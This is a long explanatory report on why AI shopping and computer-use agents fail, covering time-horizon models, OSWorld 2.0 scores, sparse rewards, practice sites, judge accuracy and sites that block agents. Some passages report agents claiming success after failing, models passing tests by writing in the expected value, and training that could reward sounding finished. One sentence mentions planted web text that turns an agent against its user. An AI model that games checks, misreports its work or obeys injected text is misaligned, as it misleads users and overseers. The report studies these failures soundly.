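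A wrong size takes one click to fix in the basket but requires a return once the order is placed, so in shopping the repair rate r should count only the errors that the agent fixes before it pays. Suppose the agent eventually notices 90% of its errors, but half of those only after placing the order. Its useful repair rate is then 45%, and it succeeds on 76% of 50-step tasks instead of 95%.

These formulas show which improvements would help most, but they are poor evidence about why agents fail, because you can fit them to almost any success rate by adjusting the error rate, the share of harmless errors and the repair rate.

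### An agent's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the simple version of the argument to real results from METR, which had estimated how long 170 software, reasoning and research tasks take a human expert and measured how often agents complete tasks of different lengths. METR defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon is measured in human working time, and the agent itself may take much less time or more.

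Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human work that a task contains. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so the 50% horizon acts as a half-life. If T is the half-life and t is the length of the task:

success rate = 0.5^(t / T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is the same formula as for steps, but with task length measured in minutes.

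The model implies that agents are highly reliable only on very short tasks. An agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, 90% on tasks a seventh as long, 99% on tasks a seventieth as long, and 99.9% on tasks about a seven-hundredth as long. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks. Ord's formula predicts 19 minutes for 80%, fairly close to METR's estimate. Across models, METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the task length for 80% success at between a quarter and a sixth of the length for 50% success, somewhat shorter than the third that Ord's formula predicts.

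The people in METR's data did not fit the model. They succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks, so the model predicts a 0.4% success rate on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was over 20%. (Ord's essay gives the prediction as 6.25% because it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, whereas the model squares it.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also noted that the data combined people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern.

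In February 2026 Ord dropped the constant rate for agents as well. In Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, the reason is a new analysis of METR's data that allowed the failure rate to change with task length:

success rate = 0.5^((t / T)^k)

If k is 1, this is the half-life model. If k is below 1, the failure rate appears to fall as a task goes on. Every model in the analysis had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, and people had a k of about 0.37. The table shows how much the value of k matters for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

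| | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a 4-hour task | 6% | 20% |
| Success on a 15-minute task | 84% | 74% |
| Longest task with 90% success | 9 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| Longest task with 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |

The revised model predicts more success on very long tasks and less on short ones, and most shopping tasks are short. The three-second figure is uncertain, though. Ord notes that METR's own curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long, so the data don't establish how long a task an agent can do with 99% reliability. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

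### Do agents get worse as they go?

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's success curves compare different tasks and never follow the failure rate within one. A falling failure rate inferred from these curves therefore does not show that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has got through the early part of a task.

The earlier example of familiar and awkward sites shows why. On each kind of site, the agent's error rate stays the same throughout a task. Overall, the agent completes 67% of 50-step tasks and 37% of 300-step tasks. If every task had the same constant error rate, a 67% completion rate at 50 steps would drop to 9% at 300. The overall failure rate seems to fall only because the awkward tasks fail early, which leaves mostly easy ones. Zhao proves that, if tasks differ in difficulty in the same way at every length, a measured k of 0.6 sets only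 a lower limit on the k within each task. The failure rate within a task could therefore be falling, constant or rising.

Repeated attempts at the same tasks can help test whether each task has its own constant failure rate. If it does, the chance that two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one attempt at a two-hour task succeeds. Zhao describes another group's work that used METR's repeated runs in a similar way and found a k above 1, which would mean that agents become more likely to fail as they go. But that result also depends on assuming that the first steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one.

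Zhao tested this assumption on an artificial task in which a program could check every step. Four experiments with two open reasoning models compared two versions of the task, one twice as long as the other. In each experiment, the models were less accurate on the first steps, which both versions shared, when the task was longer. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to explain more of the drop than any other factor, although for one model they added only 144 tokens. A long task can therefore be harder from the first step, before any errors have built up.

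Sinha and colleagues found another way long tasks can go wrong. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Each turn required only a look-up and an addition, with no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs.

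Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns that the model could see. Even with a fully correct record, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the record alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further when the researchers inserted wrong answers, and the more they inserted, the further it fell. Larger models were no less affected by the wrong answers.

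This finding is less worrying for current agents. Models that reason before they answer were not affected by earlier mistakes in the record, and they could carry out far more steps at once. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single reply and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432, while DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning, could not complete four. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing 2,100 steps, its error rate was about 0.03% per step. An agent with that error rate would complete 98% of 64-step purchases.

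Shopping agents do much worse than that, so slips in carrying out a known plan can explain only a little of their failure. In the word test, the model had the plan and all the facts in front of it, while a shopping agent has to work out what to do next from an unfamiliar page.

### Task lengths for programming and computer use

The half-life research mostly concerns programming. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR estimated time horizons in other fields from published test scores, including scores on two tests of computer use, OSWorld and WebArena. The horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, mathematics and science questions. As of March 2025, the best agents succeeded half the time on programming tasks that take a person roughly 100 minutes. A horizon 50 times shorter is about two minutes, barely enough time for a person to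 compare a few televisions.

The computer-use horizons were growing about as fast as the others but lagged them by about two years. METR suggested that poor tools were one cause of the lag, since OSWorld's designers had traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Inaccurate clicks would not explain the equally poor results on WebArena, where agents could read the page code.

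The estimates for computer use are rough. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it had to assume that success falls with task length at the same rate as in programming. It also took human times from demonstrations and adjusted them for how often people fail. METR calls the results for any single test noisy. Its regularly updated list of horizons, which had entries up to May 2026, still covers only software tasks.

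However, the forecast has held up reasonably well. Agents now complete most of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, which typically take a person about two minutes. If the horizon doubled every four to seven months after March 2025, it would have reached between nine and 27 minutes by June 2026. A test of much longer tasks that month showed that agents were still far from handling tasks that take a person an hour or two.

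### OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as in the original OSWorld. XLANG Lab and its collaborators built the tasks around ordinary desktop programs and 31 self-hosted web services, such as email, banking and team chat. In one task, the agent must file an expenses claim by following a PDF guide, finding the amounts on messy receipts, matching them to bank records and looking up an employee number in an old report. A new email changes the claim partway through, and the agent can settle one discrepancy only by asking the user.

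The grading program checks the final result against about 27 checkpoints on average. The first three models in the table could take several actions in one step, while the other two took one per step.

| Model | Strict completion | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 |
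| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $7 |

Opus 4.8's errors clustered in particular tasks, as Opus 4.6's did on Odysseys. If Opus 4.8 had had an independent 55% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, it would essentially never have completed a task.

Agents succeeded less often on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and every model in this comparison scored zero on longer ones. Each length group contains only some of the 108 tasks, so the figures are uncertain, but the decline is clear.

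The results on short tasks fit the error-growth argument less well. Under the half-life model, an agent that completes 13% to 18% of tasks of median length should complete 36% to 43% of tasks half as long, and more of the shortest ones. The actual figures were much lower, so these agents had trouble with something other than length. Among tasks that take a person under 30 minutes, the agents' average partial score on a task was above 70% for only 11% of tasks and below 30% for 44%. One short task has a pop-up that keeps moving. A person closes it easily, but an agent clicks where the button was in its last screenshot.

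Allowing more steps didn't help GPT-5.5 much either. Its strict completion rate stayed at about 13% to 14% whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. Opus 4.8 scored higher, partly because it used about six times as much text per task.

*OSWORLD 2.0* attributes few of the failures to clicking or coding. Agents more often did the following:

- **Dropped a constraint.** They forgot a required file format or naming rule, or lost details they had collected hundreds of steps earlier.
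- **Missed an update.** In a purchasing task, chat messages changed the budget and the approved suppliers while the agent was working, but it kept to the old rules.
- **Guessed.** Some agents submitted an incomplete visa form when they could have asked the user for the missing financial documents.
- **Skipped the final check.** They submitted the expenses claim with wrong fields or missing documents. Sometimes they had noticed a problem earlier and carried on anyway.

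These errors are hard to repair because they don't show on the screen. An agent can see that a click missed because the page doesn't change, but a claim that breaks a rule from page three of the guide looks the same as one that follows it.

Every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from its own errors and repairing them. Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair. The researchers see this as a clear opportunity for improvement, and they may be right, but the share of effort spent on repairs doesn't measure r, the share of errors repaired. An agent that noticed every mistake at once and fixed it with one click would also spend little time on repairs. The low strict scores are better evidence that agents left important errors in place.

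Like shopping, parts of the test require keeping to a budget, combining facts from several pages and noticing when something changes. But the typical task is a long piece of office work, whereas a person completes a typical ClawBench purchase or booking in under five minutes. We therefore can't use a score of 20.6% on this test to estimate how often an agent would buy the right television.

### Scores since June 2026

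The scores rose quickly over the next few months. The table below is based on runs collected by Steel.dev, most of them reported by the companies that make the models.

| Model | Who ran the test | Partial score | Strict completion | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark team | 54.8% | 20.6% | June release |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% | August release |
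| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 72.6% | Not published | August release, offline tasks only |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 77.9% | 41.7% | August release, with modified tasks and grading |

Fable 5.1 scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra, but the two scores are not directly comparable. The August release changed both the tasks and the grading, and Anthropic modified them further for its Fable 5.1 run, so the model took a somewhat different test. OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model's scores are the best it achieved at any level of reasoning effort, and that the 72.6% comes from a simulation in which tasks took about 40 minutes each.

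Comparing runs of the same model shows roughly how much such differences matter. Claude Opus 5 has partial scores of 70.6% from Anthropic, 70.2% on the offline tasks and 68.3% from Snorkel AI, which says it supported the benchmark's development (Snorkel AI, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 63% in two runs and 65.7% on the offline tasks. Differences of two or three points therefore mean little, but the rise from about 55% to about 70% is too large to come from the test conditions alone. Nobody has published a similar comparison for the changes Anthropic made for Fable 5.1, so its 41.7% is harder to interpret.

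Strict completion also rose, from 20.6% to at least 31%. The newest models may do better still, but Steel.dev lists no OSWorld 2.0 score for GPT-6.2 Astra or for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November.

### StateAct: working on the files behind the screen

If agents fail because they lose track of a task, a harness that tracks it better should help without any change to the model. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Salesforce with Claude Opus 4.8. Its harness lets the model work mainly on the program state, meaning the files, databases and page code that a screenshot only partly shows. For example, a spreadsheet cell may display 1,240 whether it contains that number or a formula, but the model can use code to check which it is.

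The main agent writes code and hands work that needs a mouse and a screen to a helper. It used the helper in 28 of the 108 tasks. A checklist outside the conversation preserves the plan, and the harness summarises old material before that material fills the model's memory. When the agent reports that it has finished, a separate check inspects the saved result, using the user's original request but not the agent's account of its work.

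On OSWorld 2.0, the strict completion rate rose from 20.6% to 26.9% and the partial score from 54.8% to 61.6%, while the cost per task fell from about $72 to about $8. The gain in strict completion is only about seven tasks, so some of it may be luck. The researchers also removed one part of the harness at a time.

| Version | Strict completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Full StateAct | 26.9% | 61.6% |
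| Without the final check | 23.1% | 57.5% |
| Without the checklist and summaries | 21.3% | 58.7% |
| Main agent uses the screen itself, with no helper | 18.5% | 51.3% |
| Code only, with no screen, helpers or final check | 15.7% | 45.9% |

Direct access to the program state seems to have helped most, but the agent still needed the screen for some tasks. On the much shorter tasks of OSWorld-Verified, StateAct and the ordinary harness scored about the same (78.4% and 77.3%). Small misreadings adding up over a long task would explain this pattern, but OSWorld 2.0 may also contain more work that code does well.

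The final check was good at spotting missing or unsaved work. In one task, it found that only eight of 14 events had reached the user's calendar. But of the 76 imperfect results it received, it approved 68. Most of these contained a wrong value or a misread instruction, and the check tended to read the same source and make the same mistake as the agent. A second copy of the same model will not necessarily correct an agent that has misunderstood which television the user wants.

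Yang and colleagues also sorted the 79 imperfect tasks by their main cause. Reasoning errors accounted for 38, and faulty final checks or results saved in the wrong place accounted for 14. Another 22 involved ambiguous instructions or things the model could not handle, such as audio, and the researchers left five unsorted. They conclude that the agent is now limited mainly by its reasoning rather than its perception. That fits their harness, which used code in place of most visual perception, but it is weaker evidence about agents that still work from screenshots.

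A shopping agent would probably gain less from this approach. It can read the code of a shop's page but cannot inspect the stock, price and order records on the shop's servers. StateAct also never asks the user anything. It fully completed none of the six tasks that called for a question, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed one each in the ordinary harness.

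## Sparse feedback: learning, and knowing, whether an action worked

An agent that orders a 43-inch television for someone who wanted a 55-inch one gets much the same confirmation page as an agent that ordered the right one. It reports success, and the customer discovers the mistake when the box arrives. Feedback this rare or late is called sparse. It makes training harder because the model gets one score after dozens of steps, with no sign of which steps earned it. It also means that an agent in use may never receive any signal that it failed.

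Programming agents can run a test in seconds, and a failed test often points to the line that broke. In a May 2025 interview with Patel, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic said this was partly why models had improved faster at programming than at other work. He also said that models sometimes pass a test by working out what it checks and writing in the expected value. But shopping agents have no equivalent test, because they can't place an order to see if it was right without someone paying for it.

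### One score for a whole purchase

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make actions from good attempts more likely and actions from bad attempts less likely. With an outcome reward, the only score comes at the end of the attempt, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, gives far more feedback. Trenton Bricken, also of Anthropic, pointed out in the same interview that the model gets a signal on every token. A page of text therefore provides hundreds of corrections, compared with one for a 64-step purchase.

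One common training method has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. Suppose it tries to order a television eight times and succeeds twice. If a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. The software then makes every step of the two successes more likely and every step of the six failures less likely, even though one success may have included three pointless page visits and one failure may have been perfect until the agent picked the wrong size. Useful steps appear more often in successes, so over thousands of attempts the training gradually comes to favor them.

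If all eight attempts fail, each one is exactly average and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all eight succeed. When each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of a mixed group is:

1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8

| Success rate | Groups that teach anything | Attempts per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 54 |
| 10% | 57% | 14 |
| 50% | 99% | 8 |
| 90% | 57% | 14 |
| 98% | 15% | 54 |

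A model that almost never completes a purchase therefore learns very slowly. Language models start with a rough knowledge of how a shop works, which Douglas said lets them earn some reward early on. The bottom of the table shows a less often discussed problem. An agent that succeeds 98% of the time wastes as many attempts as one that succeeds 2% of the time, so the last few points of reliability, which matter most when buying a flight or a television, are also slow to learn. Developers can avoid some of this waste by choosing tasks that the model completes about half the time.

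### Live shops are poor places to practise

This kind of training needs many attempts that start from the same point, but a live shop can't be reset between attempts. A successful practice purchase is a real order that someone has to pay for and send back.

Sites also block agents and change their pages. In the experiments for *WebHarbor* (2026), bot detection blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks, and site changes had made 22% of WebVoyager tasks outdated. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that nearly half the tasks in an older collection, Mind2Web, went out of date within two years. If the training software counts a blocked attempt as a failure, it penalises steps that were good.

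Developers can reduce the danger of real orders by forbidding them, but then the agent never practises the part it is worst at. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Microsoft. The company's earlier system collected practice runs on live sites for about $1 per task, and the agent trained on them never saw a successful login or a confirmed purchase. The newer system still uses live sites, with a simulated user who answers the agent's questions. A separate check halts the run if a question would lead to a real account, checkout or message.

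### Practising on copies

Training an agent on a copy of a shop solves several of these problems. Developers can reset the copy, nobody pays for the orders, and the training software can read the shop's records to check what the agent bought.

*REAL*, by Garg, Caples and colleagues, was an early example for everyday consumer sites. It used copies of 11 sites, including Amazon, Airbnb and DoorDash, with 112 tasks to complete on them. All prices and dates were fixed so that every attempt would start from the same state. For a task such as a purchase, a program compares the site's stored data before and after, and gives a reward of 1 only if every required value matches. In 2025, the best model in the standard harness succeeded on 41% of tasks, while people succeeded on 96% with a limit of three minutes per task.

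Yuan and colleagues automated the building work. In WebForge, one AI agent plans a task, another builds the website, a third adds pop-ups and delays, and a fourth checks in a browser that the task is possible. Of 1,260 tasks, 934 passed that check. Across 14 model set-ups, the average success rate was 48% on consumer transactions and 57% on finding information. Both projects published test scores, but neither showed that practice on its copies made an agent better.

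WebHarbor has better evidence on that question. Its 57 contributors used coding agents to rebuild 153 sites, then trained a small model on 123 of them. They compared it with OpenWebRL-4B, which started from the same model but was trained on 704 live sites. Both were trained with the same method on a similar number of tasks (2,288 on the copies and 2,102 on live sites).

| Model | WebVoyager (live) | Online-Mind2Web (live) | WebArena (self-hosted) |
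|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 60.2% | 47.0% | 26.1% |
| After practice on live sites | 74.1% | 67.0% | 20.4% |
| After practice on copies | 81.2% | 70.4% | 28.8% |

The model that practised on copies did better even on live sites, averaging 75.8% across the two live tests, compared with 70.6% for the model that had practised on live sites. But the live-site scores for OpenWebRL-4B come from its own developers' earlier runs, and the copies included more tasks with logins and transactions, so the kind of task may matter as much as the kind of site. The gain on WebArena over the starting model is also only about six tasks out of 226. Still, the result is good evidence that copies are at least not a poor substitute for live sites.

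Generated sites are also fast. A WebHarbor site takes about seven seconds to reset. *Weblica* (2026) used Claude Code to write 2,560 simpler training sites with 44,227 tasks, and the sites reset or respond in 50 to 150 milliseconds. *MintAct* (2026) extended the approach from web pages to phone and desktop interfaces, because every practice attempt on a real system occupies a page or a machine.

The cheapest website copies are often faulty. In a pilot of 26 WebHarbor sites, 13 had visual defects and 14 had broken or shallow functions, such as buttons that did nothing. Volunteers then reviewed each site two or three times, for an hour or two each time. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that checking whether each task was possible improved training. This makes sense because an impossible task produces only failures.

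Even a good copy of a website is easier for agents than the real site. Four agents scored 4 to 19 points higher on WebHarbor's copies of the WebVoyager sites than on the real ones. The REAL copies have no CAPTCHAs and start with the user already logged in, so an agent can learn to fill a basket there, but not what to do when a shop blocks it. If the customer only asked for "a good TV", the shop's records can't show whether the agent bought a good one.

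### Scoring the steps

A process reward scores individual steps, so the model gets feedback before the task ends. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) describes methods that score single clicks, milestones such as reaching the checkout, or groups of related steps.

*TGPO* (2025) combines several simple signals. An action earns a point if it changes the page as expected, and the agent loses a point if it goes round in a loop. A further reward measures progress:

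progress = shortest possible route / (steps taken + fewest steps left)

If the shortest route to an order is 20 steps, and an agent has taken 15 steps and needs at least 10 more, its progress score is 20/(15 + 10), or 0.8. This rewards efficiency, which suits filling in a form better than comparing televisions. A loop penalty could also discourage an agent from returning to the search results after viewing each product, although people normally shop that way.

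Some useful steps look like detours. *AgentPRM* (2025) gives the example of an agent that has to leave a page to log in before it can post a comment. The method therefore measures how much each action changes the expected reward. If going to the login page raises the agent's chance of success from 30% to 50%, that step is worth 0.2.

Better feedback on steps should speed up learning, and *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* found that frequent rewards based on a site's own records helped. But the scores for steps can be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a model can learn to produce steps that look plausible while becoming less reliable. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of phone agents, a judge model that scored runs step by step was more lenient than one that looked at the whole run, and it agreed less with people.

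Microsoft uses the term "process reward" somewhat differently, for one score that covers all the parts of a task. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) define it as the points an agent earned divided by the points available. The agent loses no points for obstacles outside its control. If it finds the right product but a login wall stops it from adding the product to the basket, it can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. Separate scores let a developer avoid penalizing the agent's correct steps when an obstacle like this blocks the task.

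The process and outcome scores can differ a lot. On Microsoft's WebTailBench v1.5, an agent built on GPT-5.4 succeeded on process in 79.6% of tasks and on outcome in 57.4%. That gap can reflect the agent's mistakes as well as obstacles, because a run needs only 80% of the points to pass on process.

### Learning from recordings

Developers can also avoid sparse rewards by training the model to imitate recordings of successful runs, in which every step is an example to copy. Recordings of people are expensive and slow to collect, so Awadallah and colleagues mostly recorded another AI agent, built on GPT-5.4. They kept a run only if judge models approved its result, its efficiency and its decisions about when to consult the user. By May 2026 they had about 1.57 million steps.

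Their 9-billion-parameter model scored 63.4% on Online-Mind2Web, up from 34.1% for its smaller predecessor. We can't tell how much of the gain came from the recordings, since the base model and the teacher had changed too. The largest model in the family scored 72.3%. The teacher scored 83.4%, which the researchers treat as a rough upper limit for this kind of imitation. To improve on the teacher, a developer needs some other source of feedback.

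Recordings of people using websites still help in building the copies. Awadallah and colleagues recorded people using a type of website, gave the recordings to a coding agent, and had people review the copy it built three to five times until it behaved properly. Practice runs on six such copies made up about 13% of the training data.

### How often judges are right

When a program can't read a site's records, developers usually rely on a judge model, which decides from screenshots and the list of actions whether the agent succeeded. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, April 2025) compared the verdicts of 12 judges with expert labels on 1,302 runs. For every judge, at least 30% of the runs it passed had actually failed.

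Scripted checks make the opposite mistake of failing runs that succeeded. In the same study, about 84% of the runs that scripts passed were real successes, but the scripts passed only 56% of all successful runs. One script required the answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that contained it. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) found a similar pattern in OSWorld-Verified. Human reviewers found no false successes among the runs that the benchmark's scripts had passed, but they found about 35 successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the scripts had failed.

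Newer judges agree with people more often, with agreement of 91% on 126 runs in *EVIDENT* (2026) and 87% on 100 runs in *ANCHOR* (2026). Agreement depends heavily on how the judge receives the evidence. In *EVIDENT*, it was 89% to 97% when a separate step first extracted the relevant facts from the screenshots, but only 58% to 72% when the same judge received the raw images.

A judge can't do much better than this when people disagree with each other. Two experts agreed 89% of the time in Lù and colleagues' study, and pairs of annotators agreed 88% of the time in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026). People also miss failures. When Rosset and colleagues showed annotators their judge's reasoning, the annotators changed about one in six of their own verdicts, nearly always from success to failure.

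### How 90% accuracy produces 31% false rewards

A judge that is right 90% of the time can still give poor training feedback, because an agent in training usually fails more often than it succeeds. Suppose 20 of an agent's 100 attempts succeed. The judge passes 18 of the 20 successes (90%) and 8 of the 80 failures (10%), so 31% of the attempts it passes are failures. If only 5 attempts had succeeded, that share would be 68%.

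Rosset and colleagues measured both kinds of error for several judges, using 106 Online-Mind2Web runs that outside annotators had labelled. The last column applies those error rates to an agent that succeeds 20% of the time.

| Judge | Bad runs passed | Good runs failed | Passes that would be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, with GPT-4o | 60% | 12% | 73% |
| The same judge, with GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% | 58% |
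| Online-Mind2Web's judge, with o4-mini | 40% | 12% | 65% |
| The same judge, with GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% | 59% |
| Microsoft's Universal Verifier, with GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% | 32% |

The Universal Verifier writes a list of requirements before it sees the run, then finds the most relevant screenshots for each one. It passes far fewer bad runs than the older judges but fails nearly a third of the good ones. This is usually acceptable for training, because discarding a successful run does less harm than teaching the agent the wrong behaviour. On another set of 140 runs, it passed only 1% of the bad ones, but Rosset and colleagues had used that set while developing the judge, so the 8% is a better guide to how it would do on new runs.

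These errors also affect published scores. When Rosset and colleagues regraded a GPT-5 agent's WebVoyager runs with a stricter judge, its success rate fell from 90.6% to 71.0%. The true rate is probably between the two, because the stricter judge also rejects some successful runs.

The harm depends on how a developer uses the verdicts. If the model imitates every run that passes, 31% of the runs it imitates in the first example are actually failures. Random errors do less damage in reinforcement learning. With the same judge, an agent with success rate p earns an average reward of 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. This reward still rises whenever p rises, so training is slower but still favors real improvement.

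A judge's errors aren't random, however. If it tends to believe an agent that says it has finished, the agent can earn more reward by sounding finished. This may have happened to a mild degree in WebHarbor, whose training used a judge model's verdict on the final answer. After training, the model's score on the project's own test rose from 35.5% to 41.5% when another judge model graded it, but only from 29.1% to 30.0% when programs checked the site's data and the answer. The programs may have rejected some valid solutions, but the six-point gain is somewhat suspect because it almost disappears under their stricter check.

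### Agents that report success when they have failed

In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the basket and stopped, but the judge model wrote that the agent had bought it. In another run, the agent failed several times to apply a filter, then stated that it had succeeded, and the judge model accepted the claim.

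Garg and colleagues saw a similar failure on their copy of Amazon. The agent had to buy two items but clicked the wrong button for the second. It then checked out with one item in the basket and treated the task as complete. The page clearly showed the mistake, but the agent relied on its memory of what it had tried to do instead of checking the basket, much as the agents in OSWorld 2.0 often skipped the final check. Comparing the basket with the request before payment would have caught the error.

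*VeriCUA* (2026) describes verifiers that rerun the agent's steps in a fresh copy of the test environment and investigate the result themselves, whereas older verifiers only looked at fixed recordings. In a real shop, rerunning the steps would place a second order. A verifier could safely open the order history instead and compare the item's size and the delivery address with the request, preferably while the customer can still cancel.

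### The 2025 dispute over data and feedback

In mid-2025, Patel and the two Anthropic researchers disagreed about how much these problems would delay computer-use agents. Douglas argued in the May interview that computer use was only slightly harder than programming to turn into a task with clear feedback, and not fundamentally different. He thought the labs had worked on programming first because it was more valuable and easier, and that computer use would follow once they put in the effort.

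Patel disagreed in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, arguing that as tasks got longer, an agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, and that this should slow progress. Patel also pointed out that the internet contains a vast amount of text to learn from but no comparable record of people using computers. Patel considered whether models could build their own practice websites, but expected even simple-sounding ideas to take years to get right. In a comment on the essay, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed that models were worse than people at judging their own work and needed more examples to learn from, but saw these as differences of degree that were already shrinking.

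The essay made the researchers' forecast sound firmer than it was. According to Patel, they expected an agent to be able to do someone's taxes by the end of 2026, from finding the receipts to filing the form. In the interview, Douglas had said this would happen "if someone cares about it", and didn't expect an agent to do taxes by May 2026 "with a high degree of trust". Douglas was much more definite about easier tasks, answering "Yeah, totally" when asked if flight booking would be solved by May 2026, and saying that agents would "absolutely" handle company expense reports reliably by the end of that year.

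The flight forecast was wrong. On ClawBench in April 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 2 of 13 travel tasks, and later runs were still far from reliable. With a few weeks of 2026 left, the forecast for expense reports also looks too optimistic. In June, agents still got the expenses claim wrong in OSWorld 2.0, and the best published strict completion rate on that test remains below half.

Agents have improved faster on shorter tasks than Patel expected. The best scores on OSWorld-Verified roughly doubled between July 2025 and August 2026, and agents have nearly solved Online-Mind2Web. The shortage of recordings was less of an obstacle than it seemed, because coding agents became good enough to build thousands of practice sites. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser.

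So Douglas was largely right about how progress would come but expected it too soon. Patel was too pessimistic about short tasks, but the scores are close to Patel's prediction that agents in 2026 and 2027 would give impressive demonstrations and still be unable to manage a long project alone. Patel gave even odds that an agent could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028.

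## Sites that refuse agents, and checkout built for them

An agent that makes no mistakes can still fail to buy a television because the shop refuses to serve it. Four parties can stop an online order: the shop, the security company that guards its website, the card network, and the bank that issued the card. If each independently allows 90% of legitimate agents' purchases, even a flawless agent completes only 0.9^4, or 66%, of its purchases.

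Those percentages are illustrative, but blocking on that scale does happen. Bot detection stopped about 38% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks in the WebHarbor experiments. Other agents have completed 97% of the tasks in the same test, so blocking probably depends a lot on who runs the agent and how it connects.

### How sites recognise agents, and why they object

A site can spot an agent most simply when the agent identifies itself. Every browser sends websites a short line of text (the user-agent string) that names the browser, and an AI company can put its agent's name there. Sites also look at indirect signs, such as whether a visitor connects from a data centre or a home, how fast it moves between pages, and whether it passes a CAPTCHA. Security software combines these signs into an estimate of risk, then admits the visitor, tests it further or blocks it.

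Security companies developed such checks to stop programs that try out stolen cards or buy up concert tickets, and legitimate shopping agents show many of the same signs. The bank Chase warns customers in *AI enabled scams to look out for* that fraudsters now use bots that mimic shopping bots. According to nocash.ro's *Merchants losing revenue as fraud systems misclassify AI shopping agents* (2026), the card-dispute company Chargebacks911 says that fraud systems are also turning away genuine orders from agents. Chargebacks911 has a commercial interest in shops worrying about this, but the problem is likely in systems that learned what normal shopping looks like from human customers.

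Companies most often object to agents because of fraud. Revell (2026), in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams, fraud*, reported in September that a group of global banks feared agents would expose card details and weaken payment security. Text planted on a web page can also make an agent act against its user's wishes. Companies also complain about server load, since an agent may open dozens of pages without placing an order, and the shop pays to serve each one.

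Shops also lose money when people stop looking at their pages. Brands pay for sponsored places in search results because shoppers see them, but the models that Allouah and colleagues tested were slightly less likely to choose a product labelled "Sponsored". Agents also come between shops and their customers. Michele Herron of Visa said in PYMNTS's *Visa Says Payment Choice Keeps High-Value Shoppers at Checkout* that merchants often can't tell which existing customer an agent is working for, and don't want to lose their loyalty schemes. In American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*, the consultant Daniela Hawkins similarly warned that customers may start opening their AI agent instead of their bank's app.

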